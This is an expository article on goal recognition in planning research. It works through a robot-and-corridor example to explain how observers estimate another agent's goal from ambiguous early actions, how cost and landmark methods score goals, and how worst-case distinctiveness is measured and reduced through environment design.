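# Ambiguous early behavior in goal recognition: how a considerate agent should act before another agent's goal is clear

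## Why the first few actions fit many goals

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from the actions it has taken so far. The agent may be a person or a machine, and the observer is usually a program, such as tutoring software that follows a student's work or the software controlling a robot in a workshop. One of the main difficulties is that an agent's first few actions usually fit several goals. This makes it hard for an observer that shares the agent's space to stay out of the way, because it often has to act before the goal is clear.

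In one example, a person walks three steps along a corridor to a junction, where bench A is two steps to the left and bench B is two steps to the right. Before the person sets off, the probability is 0.7 that they are going to A and 0.3 that they are going to B. A nearby robot has to put down a crate. It can leave the crate in the passage to either bench without taking extra steps, but if the person is going to that bench, they then have to walk 6 more steps. The robot can also take 2 extra steps to leave the crate in a far spot where it blocks nobody.

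Each bench is five steps from the start, and the first three steps are the same for both. After watching those three steps, the robot still assigns the benches probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, as it did before the person moved. The fourth step shows which bench the person is heading for. If the robot puts the crate down before then, it is relying only on the prior.

### The terms

*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) gives the standard definitions. A goal is a set of facts that the agent wants to be true, such as "the person is at bench A". A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where those facts are true, and it is optimal if no shorter plan reaches the goal. The recognizer receives a model of the environment and the possible actions, the starting state, a list of candidate goals that includes the true one, and the observed actions.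 It returns a score or a probability for each candidate.

An action prefix is the sequence of actions seen so far, taken as the beginning of a longer plan. A candidate goal is consistent with the prefix if the prefix has not ruled it out, given what the observer assumes about how the observed agent behaves. For example, a left turn at the junction rules out bench B if the observer assumes that people always take the shortest way, but only makes B less likely if the observer assumes that they sometimes wander.

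A side effect is a change that an agent causes but its objective leaves out. The robot's objective includes the crate and the robot's own steps, but not the person's 6 extra steps. Not every side effect is bad. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) quote an earlier remark by Amodei and colleagues: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Because the effect on others is what matters, *Be Considerate* adds the return that others can expect, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", to the agent's reward. If the coefficient is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

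A considerate agent pursues its own task while considering how its actions affect others in the same environment. In one of their examples, an agent carries a shared tool for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it, while others wait. A considerate agent would weigh the effort of returning the tool against the delay to the others. The formulas assume a probability distribution over what the others value. In the case of the robot with the crate, that distribution has to come from a prior and a few observed steps down a corridor.

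### Whether the observed agent knows it is watched

Goldman, Geib and Miller wanted software that could assist operators during industrial emergencies. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) uses a distinction that Cohen, Perrault and Allen drew in 1981. In keyhole recognition, the observer watches an agent go about its normal business. In intended recognition, the agent cooperates by acting so that the observer will understand it. Pereira adds obstructed recognition, in which the agent knows about the observer and deliberately works against it. The person in the corridor might be reading a phone, might have noticed the robot and be keeping to the left wall to help it, or might not want to be followed and so walk down the middle until the last moment.

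The helpful walker and the secretive one face closely related problems. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) covers both, with plans that clarify the agent's intent for a friendly observer and plans that obscure it from a hostile one. However, *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) points out that the constraints of a task may leave no plan that is clear enough. In a corridor one person wide, for example, even a helpful walker cannot use their route to show that they are heading for a particular bench.

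An observed agent can also move from one category to another. *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction* (Freedman, Fung and colleagues, 2019) describes a game, demonstrated at a planning conference, in which a person spells a word with lettered blocks while a software agent tries to help. About fifteen people played or watched. Some players began to treat the game as a puzzle and choose moves that the recognition algorithm could interpret easily. This was an informal demonstration, not an experiment, but it suggests that people adjust to a machine once they realize it is guessing. The keyhole case is the natural starting point for the crate example, since the person is presumably thinking about the bench.

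### Where the ambiguity comes from

The simplest cause is that two goals require the same first steps, as in the corridor. In planning research, a landmark is a fact or an action that every plan for a goal must include. Reaching the junction is a landmark for both benches, so seeing the person reach it does not help to choose between them. According to *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018), most goal recognition problems contain candidate goals that share landmarks. Goldman and colleagues describe a space station on which an operator opens a panel and starts a generator. Those two actions complete one plan for increasing the power supply, and they are also the first two of three steps in a plan for producing more oxygen.

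Steps that can come in any order cause a different problem, because an observer that knows only one order will take another for a mistake or for the start of something else. To reduce power consumption on the same station, the operator opens another panel and then shuts off two experiments in either order. In a training exercise from *Predicting Student Actions in a Procedural Training Environment* (2025), students may do steps 3 and 4 in either order, as long as both come after step 2 and before step 5. Free ordering also lets an agent delay the step that reveals its goal. Suppose work at bench A needs gloves and a drill, while work at bench B needs gloves and a saw. Fetching the drill first shows that the person is going to work at bench A, while fetching the gloves first leaves both benches possible, and in either case the person need not have thought about the order.

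One goal may also have several equally good plans. If a pillar stands between the junction and bench A, people may be able to pass it on either side in the same number of steps. A robot that is certain of the goal still does not know which side to keep free, and a recognizer designed for people passing on the left may misjudge the goal of someone who passes on the right. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*. They generated five plans for building one stack of blocks, hid half of the actions at random, and gave the rest to a leading recognizer that scores each goal by the landmarks it has detected. With four candidate stacks to choose from, the recognizer identified the right one for only one of the five plans.

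They then ran the recognizer on a larger set of problems, again with five plans per goal. Under the strictest version of their measure, which requires success on every plan for a goal, average precision (the share of the named goals that were correct) was 13 percent with a tenth of the actions visible, 54 percent with half, and 93 percent with all of them. A planner that lists several plans may include some slightly longer than the best, and these may account for part of the drop, though people do not always take the shortest way either.

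People also make detours and mistakes, and try things out. In *Sequential Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017) studied students in a simulated chemistry laboratory who had to find out which of four substances react. A student who mixes A with B may be starting to test the substances in pairs, or about to pour all four into one flask. The action may also belong to a failed attempt. After seven observed actions, there were more than 11,000 hypotheses on average. Each hypothesis is a complete account of which action belongs to which plan, so there were far fewer distinct goals, but the figure shows how fast the possibilities multiply once an observer allows for error.

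In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on how much of human behavior is exploratory. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud while playing puzzle games without instructions. They note that someone who pushes an object repeatedly may be experimenting, carrying out a solution, or persisting in a false belief, and that the moves alone don't show which. Using what the players said, they found that 47.2 percent of actions were aimed at a goal, 9.1 percent at gathering information, and 28.4 percent at both. They also counted 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal or subgoal, and 136 slips in which a player's input wasn't what the player intended.

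On 57 occasions the player had not yet worked out the level's goal. This is the hardest case for goal recognition, which assumes that a true goal exists and is on the list. These proportions may carry over poorly to a workshop. The games hide their goals on purpose, and a language model assigned the purposes, although one of the researchers checked 30 segments and agreed with all of them. Someone walking to their own bench for the hundredth time is also not exploring much, though they may still turn back for a forgotten pencil.

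The last cause is that the observer may miss part of what the agent does. In an example of Pereira's, an agent rearranges lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. An observer who sees it put E on D, pick up R and put R on E knows that the word is RED. If the observer misses the final action, BED is still possible, because it also needs E on D. A robot that briefly loses sight of the junction has the same problem.

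### What more watching settles

When plans for different goals share their first steps, an observer has to wait until the plans diverge. In the corridor, even the best camera can't show which bench the person is heading for before the fourth step. Freedman and colleagues describe the length of this stretch by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of opening actions that optimal plans for two different goals can share, which is three for the corridor. Ambiguity from free ordering resolves in much the same way, because the person eventually takes a step that reveals the goal.

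The absence of an action can also be evidence of a goal. In Goldman and colleagues' example, the operator has opened the panel and started the generator. If she goes on to other work and never starts the oxygen generator, an observer should grow increasingly confident that she wanted power. This inference depends on the observer being able to see her start the oxygen generator if she did, so poor sensors make it unreliable. Better sensors would help the observer catch such actions. Waiting longer does not recover a missed action, although later actions may make up for the loss.

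On benchmark problems, goal recognition improves greatly as more actions are observed. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested a landmark-based recognizer in four planning domains, with about 14 candidate goals per problem on average. Its answer included the true goal 45 percent of the time when it was given a tenth of the actions, 69 percent when given half, and 99 percent when given all of them. The partial observations were sampled at random from the whole plan, so even a tenth of the actions could include a late, revealing one. The recognizer would probably do worse if given only the opening actions.

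More observations help only if the recognizer can use them. In the same tests, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, scored 44 percent after seeing a tenth of the actions and 45 percent after seeing all of them. When an agent has several good plans for one goal, takes detours or makes mistakes, the remedy lies partly in the observer's model of behavior. A recognizer that doesn't allow for these possibilities can stay confused even after watching for a long time. Albrecht and Stone (2018) similarly note in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that a model which assumes deterministic choices can't account for the mistakes people often make. If the observed agent hasn't settled on a goal, the observer has no goal to identify yet.

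### Acting before the goal is clear

An observer that only predicts can be wrong for a while without causing harm. If it reports bench A after the second step and the person then turns right, it can change its answer to B. But suppose the robot put its crate in the passage to B after that second step because A was more likely. The robot learns just as much from the right turn, but the person still walks 6 extra steps unless the robot can get back and move the crate first. An early action is harmful if the robot can't undo it before it affects the observed agent. A robot that is standing in the way can step aside, but it can do very little after mixing the wrong chemicals.

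Much of the research concerns observers that only predict. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) cites a survey by Masters and Vered for the assumption, common in earlier work, that the observer is static and cannot change its own state to recognize goals better. The usual scoring also suits an observer that only predicts. Gusmão and colleagues count an answer as correct if the true goal is among those tied for first place. By that rule, the language model GPT-OSS was right 67 percent of the time with a tenth of the actions visible, while naming almost five goals per problem. That is respectable for a forecast, but a robot holding one crate would still have to choose which of five places to put it.

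A helper's actions can also make the other agent's goal harder to recognize. In the block game, the recognizer treated the helper's moves as further observations, so moves toward a wrong goal made its later guesses less accurate. Doing nothing wasn't always safe either. The helper passed its turn whenever it couldn't find a plan, and a few games failed because it did so while holding a block the player needed.

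While the person is still in the corridor, the robot can respond in four ways. It can commit, acting as if the most likely goal were the true one, and leave the crate in the passage to B. It can hedge by choosing an action that keeps several goals achievable among those that fit the person's behavior so far, such as putting the crate in the far spot. It can wait, holding the crate until the person turns. Or it can probe, by acting or asking to learn which bench the person wants.

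## Estimating which goals remain possible

Choosing among these four responses requires an estimate of how likely each bench is. Most recognizers that output probabilities follow the same procedure:

1. List the candidate goals, here bench A and bench B.
2. Give each goal a prior probability before the agent moves, here 0.7 and 0.3.
3. Work out how well the action prefix fits each goal. The result is the likelihood, meaning the probability of seeing these actions if that goal were the true one.
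4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide by the total, so that the results add up to one. These are the posterior probabilities.
5. When the next action arrives, return to step 3 with the longer prefix.

The prior can come from records or from a rule. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a rule that makes nearer goals more probable, measuring distance by the length of the shortest plan. Both benches are five steps away, so that rule would give each a prior of 0.5. The 0.7 has to come from another source, such as a log of where this person has worked before.

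### Measuring fit by cost

Agents usually prefer efficient plans. If the actions observed so far would be an inefficient way to start toward bench A, they are evidence against A. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) turned this idea into a yes-or-no test, which a goal passes if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in order. A slightly modified planning program can run the test, so nobody has to write a library of plans beforehand.

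The test fails when an agent is even slightly inefficient. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent crossing an 11-by-11 grid toward one of six goals by a path that is not quite the shortest. No optimal plan for any goal fits the path, so the 2009 test rejects all six, including the one the agent eventually reaches. An accept-or-reject test also can't rank the goals it accepts, as *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) points out.

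The 2010 method compares costs instead. For each goal, a planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the cost of the plan with the actions minus the cost of the plan without them, then

P(observed actions | goal) / P(not those actions | goal) = exp(−βΔ)

The constant β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to prefer shorter plans. Suppose a person going to A reaches the junction and takes one step toward B. The shortest plan with that step takes 7 steps and the shortest without it takes 5, so Δ is 2. With β = 1, the observer expects about 12 percent of people going to A, or roughly one in eight, to start toward B. A builder who has watched people use the junction can check that figure. If only one in a hundred people going to A starts toward B, β should be about 2.3.

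As a shortcut, the method judges each goal by its best plans alone and does not add up the alternatives. Ramírez and Geffner describe a goal with four equally good plans, only one of which contains the observed actions. An agent pursuing that goal should be three times less likely to take those actions than not to, but the formula rates the two as equally likely. The method may therefore overestimate the probability that someone is heading for a bench they can reach by many equally short routes.

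For agents moving across a map, *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) proposes a simpler quantity, which is the cost of the best route to a goal through the observed positions minus the cost of the best route to that goal overall. When the observer has seen every step, this is the excess cost, or how much longer the best plan for a goal becomes if it must begin with the observed steps. Masters and Sardina prove that this quantity equals Δ whenever the observed steps are a detour for that goal, and they report that it takes less than half the computing time.

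Excess cost and Δ can differ when the observed steps lie on a best route. In an example from the 2010 paper, an agent that can't move diagonally takes its first step upward, and three goals lie above it: one straight ahead, one to the left and one to the right. Excess cost is zero for all three, so it doesn't distinguish them. Ranking them by Δ puts the goal straight ahead first, which seems fair because an agent going there had to start upward, while an agent going to either side could just as well have started sideways.

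Masters and Sardina also show that an observer can rank the goals using only the agent's current location, provided it knows where the agent started. A robot that loses sight of the person for two steps in the corridor can therefore rank the goals just as well once it sees them again. The drawback is that the ranking ignores the route the person took. If someone steps toward B, stops and returns to the junction, the robot's estimates return to 0.7 and 0.3, although most human observers would infer something from the change of direction.

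### The two benches in numbers

With β = 1, the likelihood in the crate example is proportional to exp(−excess cost). After three corridor steps, the person is still on a shortest route to either bench, so the excess cost is 0 for both and the posterior equals the prior.

Suppose the person then takes one step toward A. A plan for B that begins this way has to return to the junction, so it takes 7 steps, 2 more than the shortest plan for B. The likelihood for B falls to exp(−2), or about 0.135. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.3 × 0.135 = 0.041 for B and 0.7 for A, so the probability of B drops to about 5.5 percent.

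If the person steps toward B instead, A still has a probability of about 24 percent because it started with the larger prior. A second step toward B brings the person to bench B, raises the excess for A to 4, and lowers A's probability to about 4 percent. The formula still gives A some probability because it counts only the route as evidence, not stopping at a bench.

These figures depend heavily on β:

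| Assumed behavior | Probability of A after one step toward B | After two steps toward B |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 0.5) | 46% | 24% |
| Noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 4% |
| Nearly optimal (β = 2) | 4% | 0.08% |
| Perfectly optimal | 0% | 0% |

One step past the junction can eliminate a bench only if the robot assumes the other agent always acts optimally. If the robot allows for any noise in that agent's behavior, neither bench's probability ever reaches zero, so the robot needs a cutoff to decide which goals still count as consistent. After one step toward A, B is still consistent with a cutoff of 5 percent but not with a cutoff of 10 percent. The right cutoff depends on how much harm the robot would do by being wrong.

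Keeping only the most probable goal is less safe than using a threshold. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) assumes equal priors and uses a recognizer that returns the goals with the highest probability. Under that assumption, both benches stay on the list until the junction, but if the priors were 0.7 and 0.3, the same rule would drop B before the person had done anything to suggest they weren't going there.

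The estimate also depends on the formula. After one step toward B, the 2010 method gives A a probability of 22 percent instead of 24. Masters and Sardina's version gives 36 percent, because it assigns a likelihood of only one half to a goal whose best route contains the observed steps. The two published methods thus differ by 14 points in a corridor that no route avoids, although Masters and Sardina expect such differences to have little effect.

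### Counting landmarks instead

A recognizer can also score goals without comparing route costs. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) computes each goal's landmarks once, then scores the goal by the share of them the agent has achieved. A variant gives more weight to landmarks that few other goals share. Each bench has five landmarks after the start, one for each step. At the junction, the agent has achieved three of the five for each bench. After one step toward B, it has achieved four of B's landmarks and still three of A's.

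These scores don't use a prior, so the robot's knowledge that this person usually works at bench A has no effect on them. They also don't measure how much effort it would take to turn back. But they are fast to compute. In Gusmão and colleagues' 2026 tests, a landmark recognizer averaged 1.7 to 4.5 seconds per problem, compared with about 16 seconds for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner's slowest setup needed about 20 minutes for some puzzles. A person walks three steps in a couple of seconds, so a robot in a workshop would do better to compute the route costs in advance, as Masters and Sardina suggest for places with known entrances and destinations.

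### Accuracy as more of the plan becomes visible

Ramírez and Geffner tested their 2010 method on puzzles in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the method used exact plan costs, the true word was always among the top-ranked candidates, but an average of six words tied for first place when only a tenth of the actions were visible. That average fell to 3.25 words with 30 percent of the actions visible, 2.23 with half, and 1.13 with all of them.

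Another test used a fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds, so its cost estimates are rough. With a tenth of the actions visible, the true word was never among the top candidates. It was among them half the time with 30 percent of the actions visible, and 73 percent of the time with all of them visible. Each level had only 15 problems, but the pattern makes sense because small errors in cost matter most when there is little evidence to outweigh them.

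Gusmão and colleagues give recent figures for language models on their version of the block problems, with about 20 candidate goals. Average precision (the share of named goals that were correct) was as follows.

| Share of actions visible | Average number of actions | Landmark recognizer | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 38% | 20% | 12% |
| 30% | 4.9 | 51% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 7.7 | 59% | 44% | 27% |
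| 100% | 14.5 | 86% | 95% | 60% |

GPT-OSS, a fairly small open-weight model, overtakes the landmark recognizer only once it has seen the whole plan. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the tests, included the true goal in its answer for 47 percent of problems across all four planning domains when it had seen 10 percent of the plan, but for only 37 percent when it had seen 30 percent. The average number of goals it named fell from 4.6 to 2.0 over the same range, so it seems to have narrowed its list faster than the evidence justified.

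Like Gusmão and colleagues, Ramírez and Geffner sampled actions from the whole plan, so none of these scores comes from an unbroken sequence of opening actions. The sampling may have raised the language models' scores, but it may also have lowered them, because the gaps made some sequences look impossible and the models weren't told in the prompt that actions might be missing. In one such case, GPT-OSS gave every goal the same score. A robot that watches from the first step would avoid that problem.

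The grid walk from the 2010 paper shows how a recognizer's estimates change as it observes more of an agent's steps. The agent was heading for goal E. Up to step 3, the leading candidates were A, B and C. After step 7 they were D and C, and E led alone only after step 11. A robot that acted on the leading candidate would have been wrong for at least the first several steps, even though the recognizer was working as designed.

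### How the estimates go wrong

A wrong prior does the most damage early, because the corridor steps can't correct it. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.99 for A but the person goes to B, the formula still gives A about 64 percent after two steps toward B, when the person is already at the bench. A builder can catch this by recording the robot's estimates and where each walk ends. Of the walks on which the robot gave A 70 percent at the junction, about 70 percent should end at A.

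Language models can have an unintended prior over goals. Gusmão and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to favor whichever goal was listed first. Asking again with the goals in a different order would show whether the answer depends on the order.

An estimate can also go wrong by growing more confident while the agent does nothing informative. For example, the robot might measure the person's heading ten times a second for three seconds in the corridor, using a slightly tilted camera that makes each reading look 1.1 times as likely under A as under B. If the robot treats the 30 readings as independent evidence, the probability of A rises from 70 to almost 98 percent before the person reaches the junction. When the probabilities change while the excess costs of A and B stay equal, the estimate may have this fault.

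Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, guard against this in a system that helps people steer a robot arm with a joystick. They average the joystick input over one second and cap the probability of any goal at 0.95. The cap lets the system recover from a wrong estimate, but it doesn't remove the bias. The robot starts helping when a goal's probability reaches 0.8, and a run of biased readings would easily push it past that point.

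A considerate agent can also mistake the effects of its own actions for evidence, as the helper in the block game did when it counted its own moves as observations. Fu and colleagues' robot arm combines the person's input with its own to move, but it updates the goal probabilities using only the person's input. This separation is necessary, but it wouldn't be enough for the robot with the crate, because the crate changes which route is best for the person.

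The robot has to recompute route lengths whenever it changes the environment. Suppose it has blocked the passage to B with a crate, and the 6-step detour begins with a left turn at the junction. A person going to B now turns left. If the robot still uses the old map, that step lowers its probability for B to 5.5 percent, and it concludes that it was right to block the passage. If its map includes the crate, the left turn is on the best route to either bench, so the probability of B stays at 30 percent.

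### Goals that are not on the list

*GRAIL* (2026) notes that much of the field assumes a closed, known set of candidate goals. Pozanco and colleagues, who study how police might intercept a fugitive, state this assumption explicitly. They also assume that the agent's goal doesn't change and that the agent pursues it by a nearly optimal plan. A person in a workshop who turns back for a pencil can violate all three assumptions.

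The usual calculation can't show that a goal is missing from the list, because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one. If the person reaches the junction and then walks back to where they started, the excess cost rises to 6 for both benches. Each likelihood drops from 1 to about 0.0025, but because both drop equally, the robot still reports probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A recognizer should therefore also check the likelihoods themselves to see whether any listed goal explains the actions well.

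Particle filters can keep the list of possible goals open. These algorithms maintain a set of weighted guesses, called particles, and reweight them as evidence arrives. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) uses particles that each combine a goal with a partial plan, which allows for agents that think only a few steps ahead, but its goals still come from a given set. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) adds goals during observation. For instance, when an agent stacks the letter I on the letter N, the model adds "pink" to the words the agent might be spelling.

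In Fu and colleagues' system, a language model reads a description of the scene and, in many separate attempts, proposes goals such as opening the oven. The system groups proposals that mean the same thing and stops collecting them once it estimates a 95 percent chance that the next one would match an existing group. It drops goals that came up only once. Each remaining goal starts with a weight that matches how often the model proposed it, and gains weight when the person's joystick movements point the same way as the robot's own movements toward that goal would. If the person's movements point away from every candidate, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes the mismatch into account when it proposes the next set of goals.

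Twelve people used the system for tabletop tasks, and eleven preferred it to the three alternatives, which included steering the arm without help. With the system, they succeeded about as often and took about as long as they did without help, but used the joystick for less of that time. The system also identified goals more accurately than CASPER, an earlier system that commits to a single guess. The study was small, its participants had an average age of 22, and it didn't measure how early in a movement the guesses became correct.

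The 95 percent estimate also describes the language model's proposals, which may differ from what people want. Suppose the model makes 40 proposals for the person in the corridor: 28 for bench A, 10 for bench B, one for the sink and one for the door. The estimate reaches 95 percent, so the system discards the sink and the door and gives the benches starting probabilities of 74 and 26 percent. If the person is going to the sink, the system has already discarded their goal. If they want the fire extinguisher, which the model never proposed, the estimate doesn't show that a goal is missing.

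## Measuring and shortening the ambiguous stretch in advance

Before anyone starts moving, a builder can work out how long the ambiguity could last from the workshop's layout, the list of goals, and assumptions about how people behave. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) proposed worst-case distinctiveness (WCD), the measure used earlier for the corridor. They also proposed lowering WCD by changing the environment before anyone uses it, and named this task goal recognition design.

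### The longest shared opening

The 2014 version makes three assumptions: agents follow optimal plans, every action has its expected result, and the observer sees every action. An action prefix is then non-distinctive if it begins an optimal plan for each of two different goals. The WCD of two goals G and H is the length of the longest prefix of this kind:

WCD(G, H) = max |π|, over every π that begins both an optimal plan for G and an optimal plan for H

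Here π is a sequence of actions and |π| is the number of actions in it. The WCD of an environment is the largest WCD of any pair of its goals. Checking pairs is enough, because an opening that fits three goals also fits any two of them.

In the crate example, the longest such prefix is the three corridor steps, so the WCD is 3.

If a prefix fits two goals, every shorter prefix of it fits them too. So under the three assumptions, ambiguity doesn't return once it ends. After more actions than the WCD, at most one goal still fits.

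This guarantee requires a yes-or-no test of which goals still fit the person's behavior. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, point out that the guarantee doesn't hold for Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, which ranks goals by cost differences. With that method, a robot that ignores goals below 10 percent probability would rule out bench B after one step toward A, then have to reconsider it if the person returned to the junction.

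### Computing it with a planner

The obvious way to find the WCD is to list every optimal plan for every goal and compare them. That is easy in the corridor, where each bench has one shortest route, but there are 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners of an 11-by-11 grid. The 2014 paper avoids the list by compiling the question into a planning problem, which means rewriting it so that an ordinary planning program can answer it. The method works as follows:

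1. Put two imaginary walkers at the start, one for each goal.
2. Let them take the same action together at a small discount. Two separate steps cost 2, and a joint step costs 2 − ε.
3. Add a free "split" action. Before it the walkers can only move together, and after it they can only move separately, at the full price.
4. Ask the planner for the cheapest way to get both walkers to their goals. The number of joint steps before the split is the WCD.

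The discount rewards the planner for delaying the split. All the discounts together must be worth less than one step, or the walkers might take a detour just to stay together. Keren and colleagues prove that any discount ε below 1 divided by the cost of the second most expensive goal is small enough, because no shared opening can be longer than that goal's plan. For two benches five steps away, any ε below 0.2 works.

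With ε = 0.1, three joint steps cost 5.7 and the four separate steps after the junction cost 4, for a total of 9.7. Splitting at the start costs 10. If the walkers stay together for one step past the junction toward B, the walker for A has to come back, and the total is 11.6. The planner therefore chooses the plan that costs 9.7, and the builder reads off a WCD of 3 from its three joint steps.

Each pair of goals needs its own planning problem, so an environment with 20 goals needs 190. In the 2014 tests on 710 problems from four planning domains, the average time per problem ranged from 0.4 seconds for navigating a grid to 27.5 seconds for delivering packages. A simpler search, which extends shared openings one action at a time, took between 7.4 and 59.6 seconds.

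### People who waste steps

*Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) dropped the assumption that agents always take an optimal plan. Its agents may stray from one innocently or to hide their goal. The 2019 version gives each goal a budget, and an agent pursuing that goal may follow any plan that costs no more than the optimal plan plus the budget. When the observer sees everything, the start of a plan is ambiguous as long as it can be completed within budget for at least two goals.

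Suppose people in the workshop may waste up to two steps. Someone can walk to the junction, take one step toward B and come back, using five steps in all. Either bench is still two steps away, and the limit is seven, so the sixth step must take them toward their bench. The WCD is therefore 5. With a budget of one wasted step, the WCD would stay at 3, because a step aside and the step back would waste two.

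The larger budget also delays recognition of people who waste no steps. After the person takes one step toward B, bench A has an excess cost of 2, which is within the budget. The robot can't rule out A until the person takes the fifth step and arrives at B.

To compute the larger WCD, the planner must count each imaginary walker's steps so that neither exceeds its limit. The builder has to choose that limit. Under the noisy-behavior model described earlier, any amount of wandering has some probability, so no limit covers every walk. A builder could record a few hundred walks and choose a limit that covers 99 percent of them. The WCD would then be a bound that about one walk in a hundred could exceed.

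### Actions the observer misses

So far, an agent's goal has been unclear only because its actions also fit another goal. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions*, add agents whose actions would reveal their goal if anyone saw them. In their example, a truck starts at location 1 with two parcels, and a third parcel is at location 2. One possible goal is to take the first parcel to location 2 and the other two to location 3. The other is to take the first parcel to location 3 and the third to location 1.

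An observer who sees everything knows the job by the end of the second action. Both jobs begin by loading the first parcel, and then the truck either loads the second parcel or drives off without it, so the WCD is 1. If a roof hides the loading and unloading, the observer sees only the driving. Both jobs require driving from location 1 to 2 to 3, so only the drive back to location 1 distinguishes them. A truck on the first job never drives back, so it completes all eight actions without revealing its job, and the WCD rises to 8. A single sensor that detects the loading of the second parcel reduces the WCD to 1 again.

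When the observer misses some actions, the measure also depends on which goal the agent is pursuing. A truck on the second job can take at most five actions without revealing its goal, compared with eight for a truck on the first. The planner therefore has to solve each pair of goals twice, once for each goal.

The same thing happens in the workshop if the robot's camera covers the corridor and the left passage but not the right one. A person who turns left reveals their goal on the fourth step, but one who turns right goes out of view. In this model the observer can't tell an unseen step from a pause, so that person can reach bench B while the robot still considers both benches possible. The WCD is 5, and a second camera lowers it to 3. Elapsed time would also help, since few people stand at a junction for a minute, but the 2016 model doesn't use it.

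The 2019 version also covers sensors that can't tell some actions apart or sometimes report the wrong one. Keren and colleagues prove that better sensors never raise the WCD, so no sensor can give a lower WCD than a perfect one. In their grid navigation problems, the average WCD was 10.1 when the observer saw every action, 13.9 when it missed some, 14.9 when it also confused some of the others, and 15.9 when the reports were noisy as well.

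### Unreliable actions, likely goals and choice of route

Actions don't always work. Wayllace, Hou and colleagues, in *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes*, give the example of a robot whose wheels slip. If the walker in the corridor is a second robot and each step fails one time in five, it needs 3.75 attempts on average to reach the junction. Their version of the WCD accounts for this uncertainty, and they compute it with Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step choices with uncertain results.

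*New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) found that the first definition didn't match its intended meaning, which is the largest number of actions an agent can be expected to take before revealing its goal. The paper replaced it with a corrected measure, all-goals WCD. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) later combined actions that have uncertain results with agents that don't always choose the best action.

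The 2017 paper also introduced expected-case distinctiveness, which weights each goal by how likely it is to be the true one. This makes no difference in the crate example, because both benches have the same three ambiguous steps. But suppose nine in ten visitors go to a storeroom behind the entrance, away from the corridor. Their first step reveals their goal, so the average ambiguous stretch over all visitors is 0.3 steps, though the WCD is still 3. A builder deciding whether to buy a second camera would probably want both numbers.

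A robot may also need to know which route a person will take. In the earlier example of a pillar on the way to bench A, a robot that wants to put its crate beside the pillar has to wait until the person chooses a side. *Plan recognition design* defines a second measure for this case, based on the plan an agent follows instead of the goal it pursues.

### Redesigning the environment

Goal recognition design starts from an environment, a list of goals, and a list of changes the builder is willing to make. The 2014 paper allows one kind of change, removing an action, for example by putting a barrier where people could otherwise step through. Its search first minimizes WCD, then the number of removals. No goal may become harder to reach, a condition Keren and colleagues call preserving "user comfort".

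The search proceeds in rounds:

1. Compute the WCD of the current environment, and keep the two plans that share the longest opening.
2. List the actions in those two plans. Removing anything else would leave both plans intact, and the WCD with them.
3. Remove each listed action in turn. Discard the result if any goal now costs more than it did originally.
4. Repeat from step 1 on each remaining design, so that the search tries every useful single removal before any pair of removals. Stop when the WCD reaches 0, or when no design is left to try.

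Step 2 saves most of the computation, and the rule about costs makes it safe. If the minimum cost of reaching each goal doesn't increase, removing actions can delete optimal plans but can't create new ones, so it can't lengthen the shared opening.

The standard example is an airport hall. Passengers enter in the middle of one wall. The domestic and international gates are both four steps ahead, one two steps to the left and the other two steps to the right. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before turning, so the WCD is 4. One barrier directly in front of the entrance lowers it to 0 and leaves both gates six steps away. Passengers now have to sidestep first, and anyone taking the shortest route sidesteps toward their own gate.

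The single barrier doesn't help if passengers may waste two steps. The WCD is then 6 with or without it, because a passenger can step around the barrier, return to the middle and walk to the far wall, where either gate is two steps away. Keren and colleagues report that three barriers reduce the WCD to 0. A row of three is enough, with one barrier in front of the entrance and one in front of the cell on each side. A passenger who starts to the left must then continue to the left wall, and crossing from there to the right-hand gate would waste four steps.

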